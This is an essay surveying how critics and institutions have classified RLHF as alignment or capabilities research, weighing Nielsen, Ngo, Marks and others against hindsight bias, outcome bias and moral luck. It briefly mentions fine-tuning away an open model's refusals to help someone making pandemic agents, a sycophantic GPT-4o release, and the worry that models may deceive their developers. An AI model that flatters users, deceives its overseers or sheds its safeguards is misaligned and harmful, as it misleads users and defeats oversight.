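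## How historians, critics and institutions have classified RLHF since 2023

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, called practical alignment work such as RLHF "extremely accelerationist". Two months later, in a defence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, Scott Alexander listed RLHF among the movement's achievements. He described it as a way of controlling AI output that many people considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Both writers connected RLHF with ChatGPT, but Alexander credited it for that connection while Nielsen criticised it.

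Critics and historians have mostly described RLHF, or the research programme around it, as speeding up AI, while governments and companies still call it safety work.

### Official descriptions

In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models. In its announcement, the department said he had pioneered RLHF at OpenAI and called the method "a foundational technical AI safety technique". The OpenAI Foundation used similar language when he joined its board in 2026.

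People write such announcements to show that an appointee is qualified, so they have no reason to ask whether the appointee's best-known work also started a race. The announcements show that RLHF was still officially classified as a safety technique, but they contain no argument for that classification. Alexander, however, was defending effective altruism to readers who associated it with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. A link to the world's most famous AI product was an impressive point in its favor, and he had a reason to credit the movement with as much as he plausibly could.

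Companies were also using the word "safety" in their public relations long before ChatGPT. In a comment on Ngo's August 2026 essay *What just happened?*, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled how the company wanted its researchers to answer questions about the risk of extinction. They were supposed to say that such fears came from science fiction, that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and that a team of experts was building it. Changing this took months of internal lobbying, mostly against middle managers. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that a company could advertise its safety work while discouraging its staff from discussing the danger, so a company's choice of label is weak evidence about the research itself.

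### Nielsen and safety that the market pays for

Nielsen is a physicist and writer who had no part in developing RLHF. He has spent much of his career on ways to speed up science, and in 2023 he wondered whether he had been "playing on the wrong team".

Nielsen compared alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them. He argued that RLHF and similar methods made AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, and easier for other developers to build on. His example of a chatbot without them was Tay, an earlier Microsoft system that users could easily provoke into saying terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he wrote, AI would still be a minor newspaper story. He concluded that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work, and that treating the two as separate had led to bad funding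 decisions.

The comparison with Tay probably exaggerates what RLHF did, because supervised fine-tuning alone would have produced a much better behaved chatbot than Tay. The Bing chatbot's early outbursts also brought it a lot of publicity and didn't end the product. Nielsen is right that a well-behaved product is easier to sell, but Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how much of the good behaviour required RLHF.

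Nielsen admired the integrity of Christiano's retrospective but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems. Still, Nielsen didn't tell alignment researchers to stop. He pointed out that people working on real systems find out when they are wrong, which often doesn't happen with abstract arguments. He therefore thought that anyone who takes the risk seriously must choose between work that speeds up AI and work that may never produce useful results. He called this the alignment dilemma and said he was torn.

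Nielsen sounded less torn two years later. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he uses RLHF to illustrate what he considers the basic mistake of assuming that controlling AI is the same as being safe from it. He compares people who pursue alignment for its own sake to a swimmer who trains only for arm strength, improving for a while and then getting worse at swimming. In his view, the main danger of very capable AI is the power it gives to whoever has it, including the power to make weapons that could kill most of humanity, and one well-behaved system is little protection if other people can build a badly behaved one. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make pandemic agents.

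On this view, anyone who has a copy of a model can undo RLHF's benefits by training away the model's refusals, but the downside, the investment that a polite chatbot attracted, cannot be undone. The argument is weaker for models that companies keep on their own servers, although Nielsen expects the ideas behind those models to spread as well.

Nielsen calls alignment work "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it when their customers want it. As the companies grow, they pay for more of it, and it starts to look like the most important part of safety. Work that nobody can sell, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies, stays small. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of extinction or something about as bad, and adds that he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work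 makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society.

RLHF fails that test. But the test is based on the assumption that concentrated power is the main problem, and someone more worried about an AI takeover would also want to know whether the work makes a takeover less likely. Nielsen himself says that alignment methods reduce the danger of losing control, at least in the short term. His classification therefore follows from his view of the danger, and someone with a different view can accept all his facts about RLHF and still call it safety research.

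Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* is a reply to people who say that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. Conjecture argues that progress is close to exponential for a while, so a small step taken slightly early can have large effects later. This is true of how capable AI will be on a given date, but less true of when it will become dangerous. If capability doubles every year, a single step that adds 10% brings every later milestone forward by

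$$\log_2 1.1 \approx 0.14 \text{ years},$$

or about seven weeks, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. To do more than that, the step has to raise the rate of growth, for example by attracting investment, which is what critics think ChatGPT did.

### Hao and Mallaby

Two journalists have told parts of this story in books. Hao's *Empire of AI* covers OpenAI, and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) covers Hassabis and DeepMind. Ngo cites both as outsiders who noticed that arguments about safety had backfired, though he thinks each is only partly right.

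Mallaby writes that the aggressive scaling of GPT-2 favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Christiano, the one of the three most closely identified with RLHF, told Ngo that he hadn't supported the scaling.

Mallaby's account of Irving is more useful because it describes what Irving did after moving to DeepMind. Irving knew that OpenAI had built unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he told his new colleagues that they had to do better. Hassabis thought that language was of limited value without experience of the physical world. Irving replied that people have that experience and that their writing contains much of what they have learned from it. DeepMind then began a serious effort to build large language models. If Mallaby is right, Irving, who wanted language models for work on debate,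 brought the urgency of a race from OpenAI to DeepMind.

Hao is more interested in how OpenAI justified itself. Amodei told her that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so researchers should practise on systems that posed some of the same difficulties. She points out that this reasoning works only if AGI was coming anyway, which she denies. In her view, only OpenAI could have set off the race to build enormous models, because of its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she gives too little weight to how fast computing was improving, and that she often tries to score points against the technology industry in her book.

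Their disagreement affects how much blame safety researchers deserve. The people who gave OpenAI safety reasons for building larger models made an enormous difference if only OpenAI could have started the race, but a much smaller one if better hardware would soon have led others to the same models. Either way, these passages are about scaling, and RLHF appears in them as one of Amodei's reasons for wanting stronger models, which doesn't make the training method itself capabilities research. Both authors also knew about the race when they wrote, and people explaining how a race began tend to make the decisions that led to it look more important than they seemed at the time.

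### Ngo's case against the old label

*What just happened?* is the most detailed criticism of describing RLHF as alignment research. Ngo, who wrote it, took part in some of the events. He joined DeepMind in 2018, and in 2019 he worked with Leike and others on training characters in a virtual world to follow instructions, using methods that included human feedback. He joined OpenAI in 2021, and says that prestige was a large part of the reason. He admits that he once voted strongly against a post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

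Ngo sees very little in safety researchers' RLHF papers up to InstructGPT that a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done differently. Christiano's theoretical case for amplification relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, yet the papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Ngo recalls people at DeepMind defending work on language models as a safer route to AGI than agents trained with reinforcement learning. Anyone who believed that should have been reluctant to combine the two, but alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built large language models and then added reinforcement learning. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere.

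It would be a mistake to infer insincerity from this alone.

Ngo doesn't remember who first made the argument, and the people who made it may not have built RLHF. Someone could also think that adding a little reinforcement learning to a language model is much safer than training an agent with it from the start. The papers also contain work that a capabilities researcher had little reason to publish, such as Stiennon and colleagues' measurements of over-optimisation.

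Ngo also argues that the methods RLHF was supposed to lead to were barely developed. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither made much progress. Anthropic's researchers handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. In Constitutional AI, a model does part of the human raters' job by judging answers against written principles. Later papers used models to write tests and to help look for faults. Ngo doesn't think this helps people verify what AI systems are doing. He suspects that Anthropic now relies on AI assistance too heavily to know reliably whether its models are deceiving it.

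This is the best-supported part of the essay, because Christiano has admitted that the later methods needed far larger models than he expected. But the verdict depends on what counts as a next step. The 2018 plan for recursive reward modelling already had AI assistants helping people judge, and Constitutional AI partly resembles it. The main difference is that the plan left the final judgement to a person.

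Anthropic's first paper set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out in the essay that Anthropic had no existing assistant to improve, so it created one to have something to align. Once helpfulness was part of alignment, building Claude's predecessor counted as alignment research. He also thinks "harmless" turned political preferences into safety requirements, though the rest of his argument doesn't depend on this complaint. He concludes that "alignment research" is too corrupted to be worth rallying around, and that "AI safety" is even worse.

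Ngo doesn't simply move RLHF from one category to the other. He isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to predict effects on that scale. He charges that alignment researchers tended to produce the opposite of what they said they wanted, which he calls pessimization, and that their community accepted convenient arguments because it was afraid to criticise powerful people. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects to the concept as applied to activist movements, arguing that ordinary failures explain most of the examples. The objection has some force here too, because Christiano's misjudgement about model size was an ordinary forecasting error that explains much of the delay in the later methods without any self-deception.

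Ngo has withdrawn his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's "scaling laws" paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with more computing and data. One reader replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo said he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position as the paper's senior author. The rest of the essay doesn't depend on this claim, but the mistake matters because Ngo often infers what people wanted from what they did.

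### Marks on baselines and benefits

The fullest reply came from Sam Marks, who had defended RLHF on LessWrong in 2022 and now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. He described himself as typical of the people Ngo would want to persuade. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had.

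Marks defended starting with RLHF as ordinary scientific practice. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked well, the improvement might have come only from the human feedback that the judges provide. The researchers would have had to compare debate with plain RLHF to find out whether the debating helped. Marks thinks that skipping simple methods almost always backfires. His argument is a good reason to build and study RLHF, but a weaker reason to prepare it for use in products, because a baseline doesn't need that preparation.

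Marks also thought Ngo had assumed, without argument, that alignment research had done almost no good. He listed several ways in which things could be worse. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They often produce text that roughly narrates their reasoning, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks whose results nobody can check automatically, including safety research. These benefits are real, but Marks attributes much of them to the decision to build AI from language models, so they support the wider research programme more than RLHF itself.

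Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of this down to luck. Marks accepted the need to distinguish luck from useful work, but neither offered a way to do it. Marks conceded that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. He also said that companies can often staff alignment work on products with people who aren't motivated by safety. This is an important admission from someone inside a company, because it implies that much of this work would get done without safety researchers.

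A participant called Raemon drew a stronger conclusion from a similar observation, arguing that companies will solve the problems they can see, so safety researchers gain little by solving them early and should work on problems that are harder to notice. Without a specific argument to the contrary, Raemon would assume that commercially useful safety work is worse than useless. Another participant replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for the world to stop until someone solves it. For example, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o even though researchers had known about sycophancy for years.

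Ngo compared the situation with the years before the First World War, when each country could give sensible reasons for arming itself. Marks suggested another comparison, with an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that the army will also fight better. Ngo liked this and extended it by imagining a peace movement whose leaders had gone to work on accurate weapons, inspired a wave of investment in them, and could no longer say which of their members were still trying to prevent a war. The engineer is a good comparison for the developers of RLHF because the same improvement serves both purposes, though the comparison doesn't settle whether the engineer should have taken the job.

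### Harm, rationalisation and honest disagreement

A participant named Lukas objected that Ngo couldn't discredit an approach for the harm it had done without estimating that harm. Most of the people Ngo criticises think that speeding up AI is bad but that other effects of their work can outweigh it, so showing that they sped AI up doesn't show that they failed by their own standards. Lukas also questioned the word "pessimized". Effective altruists would have done more for animals if none of them had worked on AI, but nobody would say that the movement had therefore made things worse for animals. He thought the fair comparison was with a world in which the people concerned had done nothing.

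Another participant defended a narrower version of the charge. If people set out to advance alignment more than capabilities, mostly advanced capabilities, and then said the real benefit was having careful people in positions of power, they have changed their justification and should lose some credibility. This test is fairer than weighing overall good against harm because it judges researchers by their own stated aim. It counts more against Anthropic than against Christiano, who was already saying in 2018 that safe systems had to be competitive.

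Ngo answered that he was complaining more about a discrediting amount of rationalisation than a discrediting amount of harm. He proposed treating any appeal to a hard-to-evaluate alternative history as rationalisation by default, unless the person making it had shown a lot of integrity. Lukas preferred a community in which people try honestly to work out the effects of their actions, even if some fool themselves. Ngo's rule also raises a problem for his own claim that the launch of ChatGPT was one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, because supporting that claim requires some view of what would have happened otherwise.

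Another commenter thought honest disagreement explained more than rationalisation did. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work later will worry less about capabilities externalities now, because more capable systems will also be better at fixing the problem. Someone who cares more about how good the future is, assuming humanity survives, than about the odds of survival may also accept more risk. Either could disagree with Ngo without being biased. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out rationalisation, since people can choose their assumptions for convenience.

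A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled arguing with everyone involved in WebGPT that looking things up online was obviously not a good way to make models honest in the sense that mattered. If this memory is accurate, at least one colleague objected before the project's outcome was known, so the criticism isn't only hindsight. On the other side, a participant told Ngo about Yudkowsky's 2020 praise for the summarisation paper. Ngo was surprised, and said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time". Another reader then pointed out how narrow that praise had been.

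When a reader asked Ngo why overfitting to the contractors wouldn't change his conclusion about the InstructGPT result, he also conceded that it might greatly reduce the apparent advantage. He then shifted to arguing that Christiano should at least have discussed the result in his retrospective. That criticism is reasonable, but it has much less bearing on what RLHF did.

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, raised a problem for anyone writing this history. In early 2023 the group discussed several ideas for getting more out of language models, including giving them space to write out intermediate steps. The ideas looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group didn't write them up and worked on other things. It got almost no credit for this, and for some time had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Because histories of the field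 consist mostly of things people published or sold, they will tend to miss the safety researchers who held back and make the whole community look more like the part that built RLHF.

### A survey of alignment researchers

Most of these arguments come from a few prolific writers, who may not be typical. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed roughly a hundred alignment researchers. They generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of also advancing capabilities. This suggests that few researchers accepted the strictest version of differential progress, even after ChatGPT.

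The result is weaker evidence about RLHF in particular. "Some chance" is a very low bar, and someone could reject the statement while thinking that RLHF's side effects were far too large. The respondents were also judging a rule that might have required many of them to change jobs. AE Studio also had an interest in the answer, since it has argued that good alignment methods can make AI systems more capable. A more informative survey would ask researchers how much acceleration they would accept for a given gain in safety, and whether they think RLHF stayed within that limit.

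## Whether research can be classified by its results

Two people can agree on every fact about RLHF and still disagree about whether it counts as alignment research, because they use different tests. One may judge by what the researchers intended, and another by the problem they worked on. Others judge by the effect the work actually had, or by the effect a well-informed person would have expected at the time.

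### Four tests for alignment research

| Test | Christiano and colleagues' experiments, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Alignment | Alignment, with a product in view |
| Problem addressed | Alignment | Alignment and usefulness |
| Effect expected at the time | Probably alignment | Both |
| Actual effect | Unclear | Capabilities, if RLHF did much to cause the ChatGPT boom |

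Judging research by its intention gives the strongest case for calling RLHF alignment research, since Christiano's posts from 2014 onwards confirm the safety motive. But the test is too broad. Amodei has said that he scaled up language models so that human feedback would work on them. If a sincere safety motive is enough, then training GPT-3 was alignment research too, which few people on either side would accept. Intention is also a poor guide to large projects. OpenAI credited nearly 90 people with ChatGPT, and they can't all have had the same reason for working on it.

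RLHF also counts as alignment research if research is classified by the problem it addresses, because getting a machine to pursue a goal that nobody can write down is a central alignment problem on most definitions. However, the Tetris agent that Knox and Stone trained on human approval in 2008 addressed the same problem, and they presented it simply as a practical way to teach machines. The classification also depends on how one describes the problem. InstructGPT can accurately be described as learning what people want, which sounds like alignment, or as making a language model follow instructions, which sounds like product development.

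To apply the test of expected effects, someone has to work out what people would have predicted at the time. According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so few of them would have predicted a commercial success. Such a success was much easier to predict by January 2022, when InstructGPT was already the default for OpenAI's paying customers.

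The actual effect is the hardest to establish. Defensible estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI run from about a day to eight weeks, and nobody has estimated its safety benefits in comparable units. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo gives a more general reason to doubt that research can be classified by its effects: important findings tend to be useful in several fields. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also apply to objects on Earth. He expects big advances in understanding neural networks to be similar. Tools for inspecting a network's internal workings, for example, could also help people make it more capable. Researchers who disagree about where the danger lies will also disagree about which effects are good.

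Ngo thinks the words "alignment" and "capabilities" work best as descriptions of AI systems and cause problems when people apply them to research. The InstructGPT experiments partly support this view. Ouyang and colleagues could measure how truthful a model was, but both sides have used those measurements to argue about whether the work that produced it was alignment or capabilities research.

### When the right label changes

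The right label for a line of research can also change without anyone having made a mistake. In 2017 it was an open question whether a system could learn a complicated goal from a practical number of human judgements, and many alignment proposals depended on the answer. Suppose a team in 2026 finds a way to do the same training with half as many comparisons. The training is already known to work, and companies use it or something like it on most of their assistants, so the improvement would mainly save those companies money. We can consistently call the 2017 paper alignment research and the 2026 paper capabilities research, even though both are about learning from human preferences and the same person could have written both for the same reason.

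Cotra relied on a similar distinction in July 2022 when advising against spending much more time refining plain RLHF. Calling RLHF "alignment research" or "capabilities research" without giving a date therefore leaves out something important.

Research that seems to advance capabilities can also turn out to be useful for safety. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, makes models better at hard problems. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says that a researcher known as Janus was aware of it more than a year before it became mainstream and, as he understands it, didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Written reasoning has since become one of the main things safety researchers monitor. Janus's caution may still have been right, but this safety use would have been hard to predict.

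### An illustrative project

The numbers in this example are invented. In 2017 a safety team considers a project that is certain to help safety researchers as much as three extra months of preparation would. The team also sees a 20% chance that the method will become commercially decisive, in which case it will bring dangerous AI 12 months closer. The expected effect, in months of preparation, is

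$$3 - 0.2 \times 12 = +0.6.$$

The team goes ahead. That would have been right at any probability below 25%, the point where the expected loss equals the gain.

Five years later the method is commercially decisive. The actual effect is 3 − 12, or −9 months. If the method had never left the laboratory, the effect would have been +3 months. Judged by its actual effect, the project is capabilities research in the first case and alignment research in the second, although the team did the same work for the same reasons. By the other three tests it is alignment research in both cases, though only narrowly by its expected effect.

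### Hindsight bias

The test of expected effects is hard to apply after the fact, because knowing the outcome changes people's idea of what was predictable. The standard evidence is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing more, and told each of the others that one of the outcomes, often a false one, had really happened. He then asked all of them how likely each outcome had been.

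Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. Across six versions of the experiment, telling people an outcome raised the probability they gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled the odds. Telling them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome barely helped, since the average rise was still 9.2 points.

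In the illustrative project, doubling the odds is enough to reverse the verdict. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Fischhoff's average factor of 1.96 raises these to about 1 to 2, or 33%, which makes the expected effect appear to be −0.9 months. A reviewer would then conclude that the team should have known better, even if 20% had been exactly right.

The size of the bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study, one successful and two failed. The factor of 1.96 therefore only illustrates the effect hindsight can have.

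Fischhoff also found that the outcome changed which facts people considered important. Students who thought the British had won gave much more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution than students who thought the Gurkas had won. People may now be reading the early RLHF papers in the same way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that learning hard-to-specify goals would greatly expand the impact of deep reinforcement learning. Researchers often write such sentences to explain why a paper matters, but after ChatGPT this one looks like a prediction, or even a confession.

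Defenders of RLHF can have the same bias. Fischhoff called it "creeping determinism", the feeling that whatever happened had to happen. The claim that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF may come partly from this feeling. In a related study, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, when people believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. This is a reason to be cautious about Habryka's memory of having warned that RLHF would help companies sell AI, and about Christiano's memory of having always expected others to develop it.

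Wentworth and a newcomer to LessWrong had written down their objections by the spring of 2022, before the outcome, so hindsight can't explain them. Their comments show that some people could foresee a problem by then. They are weaker evidence of what people could foresee in 2017, when InstructGPT didn't yet exist to prompt such objections.

### Outcome bias

Even someone who gets the probabilities right may judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this in five experiments by telling people everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In one case, a physician recommends an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the quality of such decisions from −3 to 3. Their average rating for this one was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and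 −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven also showed the bias.

In medical cases, people may suspect that a good doctor knew more than the description mentioned, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the decision to take the safe $200 lower, at 9.3 instead of 15.1, if they learned that the gamble would have won.

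The finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found a large effect. The effect was smaller but still clear among those who said outcomes shouldn't matter.

A reviewer who accepts that the example project had a 20% chance of becoming decisive is therefore still likely to think worse of the team after seeing the −9. The result for the safe $200 may also apply to Anthropic, which had a working chatbot in 2022 and chose not to release it. ChatGPT's success could make that decision look like a missed opportunity, though it didn't change the reasons Anthropic had at the time.

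Looking at effects is not a bias, however, when effects are what one wants to classify. A critic who says that RLHF turned out to be capabilities research is making a claim about its consequences. Baron and Hershey's experiments count against a different claim, that the researchers must have reasoned badly, when the outcome is the only evidence for it.

### Moral luck

Philosophers disagree about whether luck should ever affect how we judge people. Kant thought it shouldn't, and Nagel starts from Kant's view in *Moral Luck*, but people do seem to let it. In an example from Pomona College's summary of Nagel's argument, two drivers are equally negligent, but only one hits a child. Most people blame that driver much more, although only chance separates the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Nagel's article began as a reply to one by Bernard Williams with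 the same title. *The case against moral luck* (Enoch and Marmor, 2007) argues the opposing side, starting from a similar pair of reckless drivers.

Williams imagined a truck driver who hits a child through no fault of his own. As Sussman explains in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014), the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child runs into the road. Williams thought we would still expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach, which he called agent-regret. Someone who helped develop RLHF could feel the same way about the race that followed ChatGPT without thinking that the work was a mistake or that it wasn't alignment research.

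Whether RLHF's developers resemble the blameless truck driver or the negligent ones depends on what they had reason to expect. There is little sign of negligence in 2017. By 2022 there had been warnings, so the comparison with a negligent driver is more reasonable. But a warning doesn't prove negligence, since many warnings are about things that never happen.

A more useful example from Williams is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint. Only success can justify his choice. *Moral Luck*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the two kinds of luck that Williams distinguished in this case. If the painter turns out to have no talent, his project has failed and he was wrong to go. But if he injures his hands on the voyage, he has merely been unlucky, and nobody will find out whether the project was any good.

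The race after ChatGPT was largely external to RLHF research, because it depended on OpenAI's decision to release a free chatbot and on how the public and other companies reacted. The slow progress of debate and iterated amplification, the methods that RLHF was supposed to lead to, was internal to the research. Critics who want to judge the research by its results would therefore have a stronger case if they pointed to this slow progress rather than to the investment that followed ChatGPT. The distinction isn't sharp, since some of the people who developed RLHF also worked on ChatGPT, which makes their employer's decisions less external to their work.

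Moral luck is a puzzle about blame, so it doesn't determine whether RLHF was alignment or capabilities research. A researcher can produce a capabilities advance without doing anything wrong, or good alignment research despite being careless.

### Boundary-work

The dispute has also lasted because the labels are useful to the people who use them. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists describe science in public to separate it from other activities, a practice he called boundary-work. One of his cases is John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who campaigned for public support. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and worth pursuing without any practical use when he compared it with engineering.

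A case closer to RLHF is the US National Academy of Sciences' 1982 report on whether open scientific communication was helping the Soviet military. The Academy separated basic university research from the technology that others made from it when arguing against government controls, but emphasised how much technology depended on that research when arguing for more funding. Gieryn observes that such a boundary can protect scientists from blame for what others do with their results.

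OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT credited alignment research with producing models that customers preferred. After ChatGPT's release, when critics were asking who had started the race, Christiano argued that the chat format and easy access had mattered more than RLHF. On this account, the harm came from how the research was used rather than from the research itself, much as in the Academy's report.

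Critics do boundary-work as well. Gieryn describes how anatomists in Edinburgh kept phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, out of lecture halls and scientific societies by denying that they were scientists. Wentworth similarly tried to exclude a rival by calling RLHF capabilities work "billing itself" as alignment. Anyone who proposes reserving the alignment label for more theoretical research does the same. The label can affect who gets grants, recruits and colleagues' respect. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who argue about it are often really asking whether someone is a good person for doing the work.

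Boundary-work explains why people care so much about how RLHF is classified and why descriptions of it change with the audience, but it doesn't show that any of those descriptions is false. Gieryn didn't think Tyndall was acting in bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical. Similarly, RLHF makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. Christiano's claim about the chat format may be right however convenient it was for him, and only evidence about chatbots can settle it.

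### For and against judging by results

The best reason to judge research by its results is that good intentions and future benefits are too easy to claim. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach any conclusion about its overall effect, and they will tend to conclude that their own work is good. Kulveit, replying to Ngo in 2026, thought that money and status gradually change what people believe, until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. If he is right, a researcher can sincerely intend to help and still be badly wrong about whether their work does.

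Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when the people judging it know much less than the people who made it, especially if the decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew. Outsiders judging an AI company are often in this position.

Suppose that, before seeing the outcome of the illustrative project, a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the true chance of commercial success was 20%, as the team said, or 60%, because the team had talked itself into a low figure. Success is three times as likely at 60%, so after seeing a success the reviewer should be 75% confident that the team's estimate was too low. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff distinguishes this legitimate learning from the bias. But a reviewer who condemned the team on this evidence would be wrong a quarter of the time. A series of results is much more informative. If ten separate projects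 each have a 20% chance of success, at least five will succeed only about 3% of the time, so a safety community that had given those estimates and seen that many successes would need to explain its estimates.

RLHF's successes with summaries, InstructGPT and ChatGPT are closer to a single result than to three independent ones, because the papers built on one another and the developers worked at a few closely connected companies. The effect of each paper also depended on choices that other people made later. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, critics would think much better of Stiennon and colleagues' paper on summaries, even though its contents would be the same.

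Judging research by its results also ignores work that people decided not to do, such as the ideas that Kulveit's research group kept to itself. Kulveit's other example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people admire for how he left OpenAI and for his later warnings about it. Kulveit argues that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo might never have joined the company, but then hardly anybody would have heard of him. If people get credit only for visible results, those who took part and then objected will look better than those who stayed away.

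It is therefore reasonable to use a group's results to decide how far to trust its future predictions, particularly when it has already made many predictions. But results are a poor way to label a single piece of research, because the label would depend on events that nobody involved in the work could control.

### Rules that people can apply in advance

A rule that can be applied before the results are known would avoid these problems. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who later co-wrote the *Safetywashing* study, proposed one in 2022. They argued that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities and avoid capabilities externalities. Their checklist for researchers counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, so InstructGPT would fail their test almost by definition.

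It is less obvious how to classify the 2017 experiments under this rule. The paper presented its method as a way to extend reinforcement learning to more tasks, which counts against it. But on most of the Atari games, agents trained on human feedback did worse than agents trained on the real score, so anyone who measured the externality would have found little to worry about. Tests on small language models would have been just as reassuring as late as 2022. To reject RLHF in 2017, a reviewer would have had to foresee large language models and what human feedback would do for them. The rule is still useful because it makes researchers think about side effects, but they still have to forecast them.

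Christiano's standard is that researchers should be able to argue that a project addresses an important failure. The 2017 work easily meets it, because a system that pursues a badly written goal is an important failure, and learning the goal from people addresses it directly. The argument would be harder to make for a project that only made RLHF cheaper. The weakness of this standard is that it covers only benefits, so a project that addressed an important failure could still meet it even if the project also started a race. Christiano also stated the standard in 2023, when he was defending work that meets it.

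In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo sorts research by its character instead of its effects, using a three-by-three grid. The rows run from engineering, through the study of models' behaviour, to the study of their internal thinking. The columns run from average performance to the worst case. Scaling up models is in the top left corner, which he defines as capabilities research. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, is in the bottom right, which he defines as alignment research. He puts RLHF in the top row and the middle column, one step from scaling and three steps from agent foundations.

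Ngo's grid would probably have produced the same answer in 2017, since Christiano and colleagues were trying to make a method work and didn't study what their agents had learned internally. Using it doesn't require a forecast of ChatGPT, an advantage over a rule about externalities. But Ngo drew the grid in 2024, knowing what had become of RLHF, and he admits that the exact placements are subjective. Engineering that makes later science possible also gets little credit on the grid. Stiennon and colleagues' measurements of over-optimisation belong in the row for the study of behaviour, but they had to build an RLHF system before they could make them.

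A reader of the same post suggested that people assembling a dangerous machine should add the parts that make it dangerous last. By this rule, researchers would have done better to study human feedback in theory in 2017 and build working systems later. The reader thought the rule still had some merit, but that there might no longer be time to follow it. Christiano would also object that nobody knew which theoretical problems mattered until they had a working system to test.

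Ngo's more recent advice, in *What just happened?*, is that researchers should make decisions as if they were choosing for many people besides themselves. In 2017 this would have meant asking what would happen if safety researchers at several companies all worked on RLHF, which is roughly what they went on to do. The question matters because a project can look harmless on its own even if the combined effect of many such projects is harmful.

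He also wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be false. Christiano's case for starting on RLHF early depended on a belief about how large a model would be needed for debate and similar methods. Saying so publicly would have let other people check his reasoning soon after GPT-3 appeared, more than two years before ChatGPT. They would have judged him by a result that tested his own argument and didn't depend on what OpenAI later chose to sell.
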